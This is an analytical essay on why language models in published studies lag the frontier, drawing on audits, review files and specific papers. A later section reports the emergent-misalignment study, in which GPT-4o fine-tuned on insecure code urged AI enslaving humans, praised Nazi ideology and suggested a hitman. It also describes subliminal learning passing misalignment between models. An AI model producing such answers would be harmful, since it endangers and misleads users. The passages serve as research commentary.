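Farquhar's team wanted to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model is asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and it sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a wrong one, even though the question is the same.

Their method exploits this inconsistency. The researchers ask a model the same question about ten times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of possibilities is. In the simplest version, if *p* is the share of answers in each group, the formula is:

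**semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log *p***

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the result is zero. If six mean one thing and four another, it is about 0.67 (using natural logarithms), and ten different meanings give about 2.3. A high value is a warning that the model may be making something up. Counting exact wordings instead would give a high value whenever a model phrased a correct answer in several ways.

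The main tests covered six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, meaning that, given one wrong answer and one right one, it rated the wrong answer as more suspicious 79% of the time. The three alternatives scored between 0.687 and 0.698. Semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and across sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

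That stability is the best answer to the objection that the models were old. If a method works about equally well on models from three developers and over a tenfold range of size, that is some reason to expect it to work on the next model too. The team also tested the method on GPT-4, but only on 150 factual claims from biographies of 21 people. OpenAI didn't then let outsiders see the probabilities behind GPT-4's words, so the team had to use the simpler version of the formula and leave out some of the comparisons. The authors note that OpenAI had made those probabilities available by the time the paper was ready. The paper was therefore slightly out of date before it was published, though more in its comparisons than in its method.

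The ranking of methods is more likely to be out of date than the method itself. One alternative, asking the model how likely its own answer is to be true, seemed to work better in larger models, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it might become more competitive in very capable ones. A reader choosing between the two methods for a model from late 2024 would have needed a new comparison.

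Semantic entropy could also become less useful even if it keeps working as designed, because it can't detect an error that a model makes every time. Sebastian Farquhar emphasised this limit when the paper came out, saying that the most dangerous failures come when a system is "confident and systematic" (University of Oxford, 2024). The paper's evidence that confabulations caused a large part of all errors came from models of 2023. If developers eliminate more of the arbitrary mistakes than the consistent ones, semantic entropy will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Testing this requires a new study of which errors current models make, and recalculating the AUROC wouldn't be enough.

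Age is therefore a weak objection here. A more pressing one was that asking every question ten times takes a lot of computation. Within weeks, some of the same researchers had developed a version that needs less. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes how it estimates semantic entropy from a model's internal activity. Outsiders can't use it on models whose developers keep the weights private, because it needs access to that activity.

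### A training effect in a very small model

The model in Shumailov's paper, OPT-125m, was the oldest of the four, but its size matters more than its age. It has 125 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released the day before the paper appeared, has more than 3,000 times as many. Shumailov's team deliberately chose a small model that had never been close to the frontier, so it was already behind before the paper went to review.

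They first trained it further on text from Wikipedia, which lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, from 115 to 34. They then had the model generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Later generations were worse at predicting real text and began to produce sentences that the original model would never have written. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the first generation still wrote about architecture, though much of it was nonsense. The fifth wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

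The authors gave two reasons for not using a larger model. By their estimate, training even a moderately large one from scratch would produce twice as much carbon dioxide as an American does in a lifetime, and their small experiments had already taken weeks. They also wrote that they could easily replicate the experiments with larger models. That may well be true, but they did not test it in the paper.

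Most of the case for larger models comes from mathematics. If a fact appears in one text in 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 texts will contain no example of it. A model that learns only from such a sample never learns the fact, so no later generation can recover it. Rare things disappear first, and with enough generations only one possibility remains.

Shumailov and colleagues also prove a version for the bell-shaped normal distribution. If each generation estimates the average and the spread from a fixed number of samples drawn from the previous one, the spread eventually shrinks to zero. This happens even though the estimates are correct on average, because the errors multiply, and losses and gains of the same percentage don't cancel out. For example, a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves 75% of the original.

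These arguments depend on where the training data come from, not on when a developer released a model. The authors describe the data for each generation as a mixture of text from the newest model, text from the previous generation and original human text. For the proofs, they assume that all of it comes from the newest model. (The published paper set the wrong share to zero here, an error that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected eight months later in *Author Correction*.) The proofs also describe what happens after an unlimited number of generations, while real developers train a limited number of models and choose the training data.

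The second experiment in "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" shows how much the mix of human and generated text matters. Performance fell only slightly when a random 10% of the original human text was kept in each generation. A critic asking whether model collapse threatens frontier models should therefore look at their training data before the age of OPT-125m. The continued improvement of models since 2024 doesn't refute the paper, because its warning concerned *indiscriminate* training on generated text.

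*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, published in 2026, cites research indicating that collapse also affects larger models and that even a very small share of generated text can cause it. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the mild decline that Shumailov's team saw when 90% of the text was artificial, unless the two lines of research define collapse differently. Testing a newer model would help to resolve this only if researchers also varied the mixture of human and generated text.

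## How old are the models in published studies, and is peer review the cause?

Peer review explained only part of the models' age in the four Nature papers, and four papers are too few to show what is typical. Three audits from 2026 cover more papers. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the models in thousands of papers trailed the best ones available. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured how old the models in medical papers were. Iacono also measured age, in 40 hand-picked papers and preprints.

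| Audit | Coverage | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 18,574 evaluations in several fields, 2022 to April 2026 | Capability gap on the test date, stated or assumed | Median 10.45 points, widening by 4.07 a year |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 11,628 medical records, January 2023 to June 2026 | Quarters from the newest model's release to publication | Mean rose from 1.33 quarters to 6.08 |
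| Iacono | 40 records, July 2025 to July 2026 | Days from the newest model's release to publication | Median 395 days in journals, 56 in preprints |

All three found many old models. Why they were old is harder to establish, because most papers don't give the dates of their tests.

### Nearly a generation behind

Gringras and Salahshoor began with 112,303 records from OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work. They used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen titles and abstracts for papers that tested at least one named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. Medicine was the largest of the five fields they studied, ahead of law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. If a paper tested several models, they counted the strongest.

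They compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Models are not all run on the same tests, so a simple average would underrate a model tested only on hard ones. Epoch therefore uses item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. It estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together, so a good score on a hard test counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Epoch fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 isn't 15% better than one at 130.

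The capability gap in this audit is the ECI of the strongest public model on the day of the test, minus the ECI of the strongest model in the paper. If a team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (ECI 142.0) when Claude Opus 4.5 (ECI 149.9) was the best available, the gap would be 7.9.

Across the 12,668 papers whose models had a score, the median gap was 10.45 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also examined four pairs of successive model generations, which differed by an average of 12.29 points. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap equals roughly ten months of progress. They also measured the gap on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and choose the better one, and found a median of 94 Elo points. By the standard Elo formula, people would prefer the frontier model's answer about 63% of the time.

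Some gap was bound to appear, since a paper can at best match the frontier. About 17% of papers matched the frontier. "Nearly a generation behind" describes the median paper, but the gaps varied widely, with the middle half of papers between 1.12 and 16.72 points behind.

The gap also did not widen by a steady 4.07 points each year. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, fell to 2.21 in 2024 and then rose to 14.01 for 2025 and early 2026. GPT-4 became the most common model in papers at the start of 2024, when it was still close to the frontier. It was still the most common in the third quarter of 2025, when it was no longer close. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, then replaced it and was still the most common in early 2026. The models in papers improve from year to year, but more slowly than the best models.

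### The missing test dates

This gap measures where a model stood when researchers tested it, which for most papers is before peer review. If Gringras and Salahshoor had known every test date, publication delay would have contributed nothing to their result. The 10.45 points would reflect only which models researchers had chosen or had been able to use.

But the researchers knew few of the test dates. They could check the full text of 4,757 papers for a test date, and only 877 (about 18%) gave one. For every paper without a stated date, they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a usable score, the median gap was just 3.52 points.

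There are two likely reasons why this figure is so much smaller. Authors who report their test dates may be more careful and choose better models. The dates assumed for the other papers may also be too late, because the 180-day estimate comes from earlier research on the time between submission and publication and leaves out the weeks or months that authors spend writing up their results. If a team tested its model ten months before publication, the audit compares that model with a frontier four months too recent.

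Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the calculation with other assumed delays:

| Assumed time from testing to publication | Median gap | Widening per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

With a delay of zero, the calculation compares nearly every model with the frontier on the day its paper appeared. Subtracting a later row from this one gives a difference that depends mostly on the assumed delay, so it is not a good measure of the effect of review. With a 180-day delay, 4.39 of the 14.84 points, or 30%, would be attributed to publishing. With a 365-day delay, the share would be 74%, although the models and almost all the papers are the same in both cases.

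The authors explicitly warn against this subtraction, and they have other good reasons. The difference between two medians isn't the median difference for individual papers, and each row uses a slightly different set of papers. The longer delays would also place some tests before the model's release, which is impossible, so the calculation moves those tests to launch day. At 365 days, this affects 5,359 papers, more than 40% of the total. A model's gap is smallest on launch day, which helps explain why the bottom row is so low.

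Papers in journals had a median gap of 12.63 points, against 2.91 for preprints, but the true difference is probably smaller. Gringras and Salahshoor seem to have assumed the same 180-day delay between testing and publication for both. If a team posted its preprint a month after testing, that assumption dates the test five months too early, when the frontier was lower, and can make the gap look too small. Many journal papers take longer than 180 days to appear, so the assumption dates their tests too late and can make their gaps look too large.

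Peer review can't directly cause a difference that existed before it began. If the journal papers really had larger gaps on the day of testing, the models in those papers must have been weaker.

### When "ChatGPT" means a model from 2023

Many abstracts name the product but not the model. For 1,897 papers in Gringras and Salahshoor's sample, the strongest model listed was "ChatGPT", with no version given. The audit's main calculation treats all of them as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, which is a fair guess for a paper from late 2023 but a poor one for a paper from 2026.

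They tried other ways of treating unversioned mentions, and the results differ a lot. If "ChatGPT" is taken to mean a plausible model for the date of the test, the median gap is 9.01. Leaving out every paper with an unversioned mention gives 7.49. If "ChatGPT" is taken to mean the strongest OpenAI model available in ChatGPT at the time, the gap drops to 2.21, about a fifth of the headline figure. This last treatment understates the gap, because many researchers used the free version or an older model.

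Of the papers whose abstracts mentioned only "ChatGPT", 189 named an OpenAI model in the full text. The gap was smaller for the named model than for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 of these and the same in the other 70. So when the main assumption is wrong, it makes the literature look older than it is. But it would also be wrong to assume that everyone had upgraded, because 46 of the 75 such papers with tests run after GPT-4o's release had used an older model.

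The coding is a bigger problem for Bin Tareaf and colleagues, because their argument about the cause depends on it. They searched titles and abstracts for the names of 53 model families and put "ChatGPT" in the GPT-3.5 family, whose last release in their table dates from early 2023. A paper from spring 2026 that names only ChatGPT therefore counts as testing a model 13 quarters old, even if its authors used GPT-5. Their published search pattern also seems to put "ChatGPT-4o", a spelling medical researchers often use, in the GPT-3.5 family, because it matches "GPT-4" only at the start of a word. The median model age was eight quarters for the 2,070 records that named GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT, and one quarter for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

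### Are medical trials slow, or do they choose old models?

Bin Tareaf's team took their records from PubMed, the main index of medical research. They could calculate the model's age for the 5,775 of the 11,628 records that named a model they could date in the title or abstract. The mean age rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

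Part of that rise was inevitable. When a developer stops updating a family of models, the family gets three months older every three months, even if researchers' habits don't change. The team therefore calculated what would have happened if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of families. On that assumption the mean age would have grown by 0.753 quarters each quarter and reached 10.92. In fact it grew by 0.329. The share of the expected ageing that researchers avoided by moving to newer models is:

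**1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%**

So researchers did switch to newer models, at a little over half the rate needed to keep the average age constant. The exact rate depends on how many "ChatGPT" papers used GPT-3.5. The gap still widens, by 0.237 quarters per quarter, when the team counts only papers that name a model family with releases in 2024 or later. But their table of releases stops at the end of 2025, while the papers run to June 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that April. Models in the most recent papers may therefore look older than they were.

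According to the audit, the median randomised trial tested a model that was seven quarters old, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. Randomised trials assign participants by chance to different groups, for example with and without help from a chatbot. They probably test older models because trials are slow. They need ethical approval, participants and follow-up before anyone can write a paper, which then goes through review.

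Bin Tareaf and colleagues reject this explanation. Among studies naming a model family that was still receiving releases in 2024 or later, they found that trials tested models only 0.02 quarters (about two days) older than those in other empirical studies. The other families, which they call "discontinued", appeared in 62% of trials but only 16% of preprints. They conclude that rigorous studies are out of date mainly because of which models researchers choose, and that better choices could fix this.

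The evidence doesn't support such a firm conclusion. Only 22 trials fall into the group with active families, as the authors acknowledge, and the confidence interval runs from half a quarter younger to half a quarter older. A larger sample wouldn't help much, though, because the authors date each model by the newest release in its family before the trial's paper appeared, whichever version the researchers used. In their own example, the model in a trial from the second quarter of 2026 is listed as GPT-4. The newest release in that family is GPT-4.1, from a year earlier, so the model counts as four quarters old. It was eight quarters old if the researchers used GPT-4o, and thirteen if they used the original GPT-4.

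Half of the 22 trials name GPT-4. Under this dating rule, a model from an active family can't look much older than the family's latest release, however long the trial took. The models in slow trials and quick preprints are therefore almost certain to look similar in age. The authors describe the rule as conservative, and it is for judging whether models are old, but it removes much of the difference in model age between slow and quick studies. As a check, they dated each family by its earliest release instead, and the overall widening doubled to 0.673 quarters per quarter. They report that check for the trend over time, and it would be just as useful for comparing trials with preprints.

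The researchers' choice of model is also hard to separate from delay in the 62%. Suppose a hospital starts a trial of GPT-3.5 in June 2023, when the model is three months old, and publishes the results in June 2025. The team chose a recent model, and the two-year delay came from the trial and its publication. But the audit counts this as a trial of a discontinued family, and so as evidence that the researchers chose badly. Comparing only the studies of active families excludes slow trials like this one.

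The ChatGPT coding probably also adds to the 62%. Only half of the trials gave a version or similar detail in the title or abstract, compared with 77% of preprints, so trials were more likely to be counted in the GPT-3.5 family by default. The label "discontinued" is doubtful in other cases too, such as Kimi. The team's table lists only a 2023 release of Kimi, but Iacono's collection includes a June 2026 preprint that tested Kimi K2.6.

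Bin Tareaf's team may still be right. Some trials surely used a weak model when a better one was available. But the team's data don't show whether a trial's model was old because the trial took two years or because the researchers chose a model that was already old.

### Before and after the test

Iacono's collection has only 40 records, far fewer than the larger audits, but it includes test dates, which those audits mostly lack. He selected the records to cover a wide range of tasks, used ChatGPT to help find candidates, and did all the coding himself. His results can't show what is typical of the field.

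Journal articles and preprints differ widely, at 395 days against 56. Journal publication can't explain the whole difference, because the two groups study different things. By the descriptions in his appendix, 23 of the 25 journal articles are about medicine, dentistry or education, but only two of the 14 preprints are. The other preprints mostly test the models themselves on coding, reasoning and similar tasks. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the field matters even on the assumed test date, with a median gap of 12.63 points in education and 3.09 in scientific reasoning. People who build coding benchmarks probably hear about new models sooner than people who teach dentistry.

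The three July preprints with models between 455 and 722 days old show that a study's models can be old even when no journal has delayed it. One team built a software-repair tool around an April 2025 version of OpenAI's o3. Another proposed a coding benchmark, and the newest model in its study was GPT-4.1-mini. The third preprint, on generating exam questions, had the oldest models but is a less clear case. It also appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference, so its authors may have posted it after peer review.

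For eleven of the journal articles, Iacono records at least the month in which the authors last tested a model. Two of those teams had added a newer model shortly before publication. For the other nine, his dates show how much of the newest model's age accumulated before testing ended and how much accumulated afterward. Where he gives only a month, the calculation below uses its last day, so it may underestimate the time after testing.

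| Subject of the paper | Release to end of testing | End of testing to publication | Share after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice for people with diabetes | 55 days | 424 days | 89% |
| Surgical exams in Persian | 54 days | 220 days | 80% |
| Creative thinking | 64 days | 236 days | 79% |
| Liver cirrhosis | 54 days | 204 days | 79% |
| How GPT-4o describes science | 165 days | 474 days | 74% |
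| Diagnosis of rare diseases | 148 days | 247 days | 63% |
| Internal-medicine exams in Persian | 54 days | 64 days | 54% |
| Medical reasoning | 89 days | 100 days | 53% |
| Detection of AI-written text | 383 days | 394 days | 51% |

In all nine papers, most of the model's age at publication came after testing. The typical team finished testing about two months after the newest model's release, then waited almost eight months for publication. These teams had mostly chosen recent models, so Bin Tareaf's explanation doesn't fit them well. The two exam papers in Persian share a lead author and tested the same three models in the same month, yet one appeared in December 2025 and the other in May 2026. The choice of model therefore can't explain the 156-day difference in the models' age at publication.

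However, the time after testing includes writing, any rejections by other journals, and production as well as review. These nine papers also probably make authors look better than they usually are. Their median model age was 300 days, compared with about 450 for the 14 journal articles without a test month. Papers with stated dates also had much smaller gaps in the larger audit.

### Why authors start with old models

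Cost is one likely reason. Developers often release a strong model and a cheaper, weaker one at about the same time. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for papers whose strongest model had a better sibling that was released within 90 days of it and was already available on the stated or assumed test date. After excluding papers that mentioned ChatGPT without a version, they found 1,981 such cases, about a fifth of the total. For a study that needs tens of thousands of answers, the cheaper model may be the only affordable one. But the audit has no information about budgets, and some researchers may have chosen the cheaper model because more people use it.

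Access can also limit which models researchers use. Four of Iacono's journal articles used OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. A hospital that can send patient data only to an approved service must use the models that service offers. Other researchers had only the free version of ChatGPT. Iacono didn't record why teams chose their models, so access is a plausible but unmeasured reason.

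Habit probably matters too. A team with working software, tested prompts and earlier results for GPT-4 has good reason to keep using it. Trišović suggests that the slow rise in a model's scientific use reflects the time researchers need to discover it, evaluate it and build it into their work, though she can't confirm this from her data. Deliberate tests of very old models seem to be rare. Gringras and Salahshoor assigned 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 to GPT-3.5 or an older model, but only 207 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3.

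Studies with human participants are slow because of the research itself. A team can't easily replace the model halfway through, because later participants would then be judging a different chatbot. In one of Iacono's papers, university students answered questions about a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, and the model was about 758 days old at publication.

### What share belongs to review?

Nobody has directly measured how much of a model's age at publication comes from the time after submission, so any figure is rough. Gringras and Salahshoor use 180 days for the time between submission and publication, which would be 46% of the 395-day median model age in Iacono's journal articles. The six Royal Society journals mentioned earlier took between 140 and 258 days, which would be 35% to 65%. For an ordinary journal article, between a third and two-thirds of the model's age probably comes after submission,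 and a little under half is a reasonable single guess. These figures include production and the time authors spend revising, so editors and referees account for less. For a preprint posted before review, the share is zero.

The result is similar when the lag is measured in capability, but it depends heavily on how far behind the frontier the model was at submission. At 12.5 points a year, the frontier moves about 6 points during a 180-day wait for publication. A model that is 3.52 points behind at submission will be almost 10 points behind at publication, and nearly two-thirds of that gap will have come after submission. A model that starts 10.45 points behind will end up nearly 17 points behind, with only 37% of the gap coming after submission. These figures are for two hypothetical papers and aren't estimates for the whole literature, but they show that the wait accounts for a larger share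 of the gap when the model was closer to the frontier at submission. Shumailov's paper on model collapse, whose model was already old at submission, is closer to the second case.

Better evidence wouldn't be very hard to collect. Many journals print the dates on which they received and accepted each paper, and Gringras and Salahshoor have already found usable test dates in 872 full texts. Matching the two sets of dates would show, for the same papers, how long the authors took to test a model, how long they then took to submit, and how long the journal took after that. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) shows that such matching can work at scale. It links 5,242 biomedical papers to the retirement dates of the models they name, with an extraction accuracy of about 96% in a small human check. Printed dates would still not reveal earlier rejections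 or the reasons for choosing a model, so somebody would have to ask the authors when they first submitted the paper anywhere and why they picked that model.

Settling the dispute about randomised trials would take even less work, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues could date the models in only 58 of them. A researcher could find the exact model version used in each and look up the trial's start date in the public registries where many trials record their plans. Comparing the dates would show whether most teams started with a current model and ran a slow trial, or chose an old model when better ones were already available.

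## What happens when newer models come out during review?

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025. Four days later, Nature received a manuscript about alarming behaviour in an older model, GPT-4o. When the paper appeared in January 2026, it also included tests of GPT-4.1, which showed the behaviour more than twice as often as GPT-4o.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also told users that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested a hitman to someone who had had enough of their husband. It gave such "misaligned" answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never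 did. The team calls this emergent misalignment.

The team posted a preprint in February 2025, and ICML, a large machine-learning conference, published a version the same year. Nature accepted another version 215 days after receiving it and published it 56 days after that.

### From 20% to about 50%

The figure for GPT-4o is still 20% in the Nature paper. The figure for GPT-4.1 is about 50%, and the abstract mentions it.

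Nature published the referees' reports and the authors' replies as a *Peer Review File*. No referee asked for a newer model. Referee 2 complained that every model except GPT-4o showed only a weak effect, around 3% or less on 48 extra questions. The team had preregistered those questions, meaning they recorded them before the test so that nobody could choose them to suit the result. The authors replied with results from GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to the same questions much more often than GPT-4o had. When the referee asked in the next round why the behaviour was still so infrequent, the authors cited the GPT-4.1 results again.

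GPT-4.1 clearly helped the researchers' case, but they had few other models to choose from. In their second reply, they described it as the most recent OpenAI model available for fine-tuning. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, during the review, but outsiders couldn't fine-tune it, so the researchers couldn't have run the experiment on it even if a referee had insisted. They also reported a weaker effect in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

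The team tested GPT-4.1 less thoroughly than the older models, using only three fine-tuned copies. By comparison, they used ten copies of GPT-4o to study how the format of a question affects the answers. Most of the other experiments also used older models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Three copies are enough to show that the effect persisted in the newer model, but the 50% figure is a rougher estimate than readers might assume from seeing it in the abstract.

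The review file doesn't date the rounds, but the replies allow rough estimates. The first reply cites papers from June 2025, so the first round lasted at least about six weeks. According to the second reply, a little over seven months had passed since the preprint, so it was written in September or October, about five or six months after submission. The paper was accepted on 19 November.

### What the referees wanted

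Referee 2's other requests had little to do with the age of the models. The referee wanted the effect shown in subjects other than code, a better way of judging the answers, tests at lower temperatures, more controls and some possible defences. The authors ran several of these tests. They found misalignment in GPT-4o at every temperature they tried. They found none in models trained on harmless lists of numbers, the controls for an experiment with numbers such as 666.

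The authors cited other teams' work on other subjects and models. Since the preprint, researchers had produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. They had also found it in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and in OpenAI's o3-mini. Referee 2 objected that these results were not in the paper. The authors asked the editor, who said citing the follow-up studies was enough.

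This is probably the easiest way to update a paper, but it was possible only because the preprint had given other teams time to respond. Referee 2's concern was still reasonable, since much of the follow-up work had not been peer reviewed.

Asking for more models and asking for newer ones can serve different purposes. A referee who suspects that a result is a quirk of GPT-4o needs to see it in models from other developers, but those models can be older. Results from a current model are needed if the referee suspects that developers have since fixed the problem, or if readers want to know whether to worry about the chatbot they use today.

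### Models that changed between rounds

Sometimes the authors change the models without being asked. The *Peer Review File* of Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) concerns a Nature Medicine paper that compares general-purpose language models with two AI tools made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The first submission tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the revised one tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Neither referee had asked for the change, but one noticed it and told the authors to address it. They replied that they had used the most up-to-date frontier models when possible.

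That reply doesn't mention that Opus is a more expensive line of models than Sonnet, so the team had changed more than the version number. It also leaves out that, on the two public question sets, the general models' answers came from February 2026, while the answers from the doctors' tools dated from September to November 2025. If those tools improved over the winter, the comparison would not reflect that. This matters a good deal because the paper's title says that one kind of product outperforms the other.

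The best defence of the result is a test the team added after a referee and the editor asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians. It used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, had typed into an internal GPT-based assistant. The team put these to six systems, querying the doctors' tools again in February. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, and the doctors' tools 3.17 and 3.24. So the conclusion still held when the systems dated from about the same time. The questions may have slightly favoured chatbots, though, because clinicians had chosen to put them to one.

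### What authors have to redo

Adding a newer model to a study often takes more than rerunning the same tests. A prompt that worked well with the old model may work poorly with the new one, but rewriting the prompt makes the two models' results harder to compare.

Grading can change as well. In the first submission, Vishwanath and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade answers to HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. A referee objected that an OpenAI model was grading an OpenAI model on an OpenAI test, so the team switched to a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This was an improvement, but a difference between the old and new scores could now come from the models or from the graders. To separate the two, somebody would have to grade the old answers again with the new panel. The team also dropped every comparison between the two groups of products after a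 referee pointed out that comparing three models with two was statistically fragile.

Some experiments have to be rebuilt from the beginning for a newer model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that one model can pick up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. They told a "teacher" model to prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A teacher fine-tuned on insecure code passed on misalignment in the same way, even after the team removed 34 numbers with bad associations from the lists.

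The effect appears only if the teacher and student start from the same model or closely matched ones. Authors who updated only the student would probably no longer see the effect, and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't occur in newer models. Updating the experiment properly requires a new teacher, new data, new filtering and several new students.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) appeared in Nature in April 2026, and its main experiments used GPT-4.1, which was then a year old, and its smallest version, GPT-4.1 nano. A diagram that Willison (2025) describes in *Subliminal Learning* shows that the first version of the study, from July 2025, already used GPT-4.1, which was 99 days old at the time. The paper also proves that a student model starting from the same weights as its teacher will move towards the teacher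 when it takes a small enough step to imitate it. Like the proofs about model collapse, this one holds whatever the model's age, so the paper needed a newer model less than a ranking of current products would.

### The cost of a rerun

Studies with people cost far more to repeat than automated tests do. The table below is based on the February 2026 prices that Vishwanath and colleagues list for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It is also based on three ratings per answer, as in their study. The other figures are invented. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word.

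| What the team repeats | Assumptions | Direct cost | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 benchmark questions on three models | 500 tokens in and 1,500 out per question | about $80 | a day or so |
| Physicians' ratings of 100 answers from one new model | 300 ratings, 3 minutes each, $150 an hour | $2,250 | weeks |
| A trial with 300 people using a new chatbot and 300 without one | $15 per participant | $9,000 | months |

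The trial costs more than a hundred times as much as the benchmark. The listed prices exclude the text that models produce while reasoning, which could raise the benchmark's cost a lot. But even at ten times the price, the benchmark would cost less than a tenth as much as the trial, and the trial's $9,000 doesn't include staff or ethical approval. The trial also needs a new comparison group, because people recruited a year later may be more used to chatbots.

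A referee's request to "add the latest model" may therefore require little work for one paper but a second study for another. If journals treated both requests alike, the burden would be greatest for studies with human participants, such as the Oxford one on health advice.

### A refresh also gets old

Suppose a developer releases a model on the day that authors start revising a paper for Science. They spend six weeks testing the model and rewriting the paper. The referees then take 64 days, the journal's median for a first decision after review, and production takes the usual 62. The model is 168 days old when the paper appears. If its developer released a new model every seven weeks, the interval between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, it could have released three successors by then.

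If the referees ask for a newer model again, the authors may have to repeat the cycle, delaying the original finding by another three and a half months. Vishwanath and colleagues stopped after one update and kept the February models in their second revision. Anthropic has since released four more versions of Opus.

Updating a paper with newer models during review can even add a claim that goes out of date. Betley and colleagues write of "the most recent GPT-4.1" and suggest that misalignment is clearest in the most recent models. By the time Nature published that sentence, GPT-4.1 was nine months old and OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is still sound, but the description of GPT-4.1 as "most recent" was already out of date.

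### Three refreshes in 40 records

Authors rarely report adding newer models to their studies. Iacono audited 40 records and found only three in which researchers had clearly rerun some or all of their tests on a successor model.

One of the three studied whether ChatGPT follows guidelines for treating prolonged epileptic seizures. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 in 2023 and 2024, then added GPT-4o and GPT-5 in August 2025. The paper came out on 28 August, when GPT-5 was three weeks old, but the researchers had not repeated the questions the same number of times for every model. Another study compared successive GPT models on medical cases and included a date-stamped version of GPT-5. The third, a preprint about a coding benchmark, changed both the benchmark and the models between versions, so readers can't tell from its scores alone how much of a difference came from the models.

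A fourth paper, on predicting people's social decisions, added a check with GPT-4o about six weeks before publication but didn't present it as an update. Other teams had time for a rerun but didn't do one. One team studying how GPT-4o describes science queried the model in October 2024 and revised the paper until November 2025 without testing a newer one. Another used GPT-5 to polish the language of a paper about a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o.

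The true number of refreshes may be higher, because Iacono counted only explicit ones. If a team replaces its models during review and describes only the new ones, the published paper looks as if the team had used those models from the start. Readers can find out about the change only if the journal publishes the review file.

### Preregistration and the choice of models

Preregistration makes it awkward to add newer models during review. Researchers who preregister a whole study record their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data, so that they can't adjust the plan once they have seen the results. They can't name a model in the plan if it doesn't exist yet. If they later replace the planned model with a newer one, they abandon the test they preregistered, and if they add the newer one beside it, they run an extra test after seeing the first result.

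Iacono suggests leaving the registered analysis unchanged and adding the new results as a dated update, including any that weaken or reverse the conclusion. Betley and colleagues did something close to this when they kept the results for GPT-4o and asked GPT-4.1 the same 48 questions.

Fixed questions still leave authors free to choose which models to report. Suppose a finding holds in only half of all new models. If a team tries three of them, the chance that at least one fits the story is:

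**1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%**

A team that tests several newer models during review but reports only one that fits its finding can truthfully say that the finding holds in a newer model. The team may not mean to mislead anyone, since it is easy to find a technical reason to drop an inconvenient result. Teams can guard against this by choosing the models before seeing their answers and reporting all of them. Referees can introduce a similar bias if they demand newer models mainly for findings they dislike.

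### When authors can refuse

Authors can reasonably refuse to test newer models if their claim doesn't depend on the newest one. In the *Peer Review File* from Nature, the authors reply that their main contribution was to show that emergent misalignment exists, and that its exact rate matters less because it varies with the model and the question. That is a good argument for the result in GPT-4o but a weaker defence of the suggestion about the most recent models. Authors who rank products in the present tense have even less reason to refuse, and they should update both sides of the comparison.

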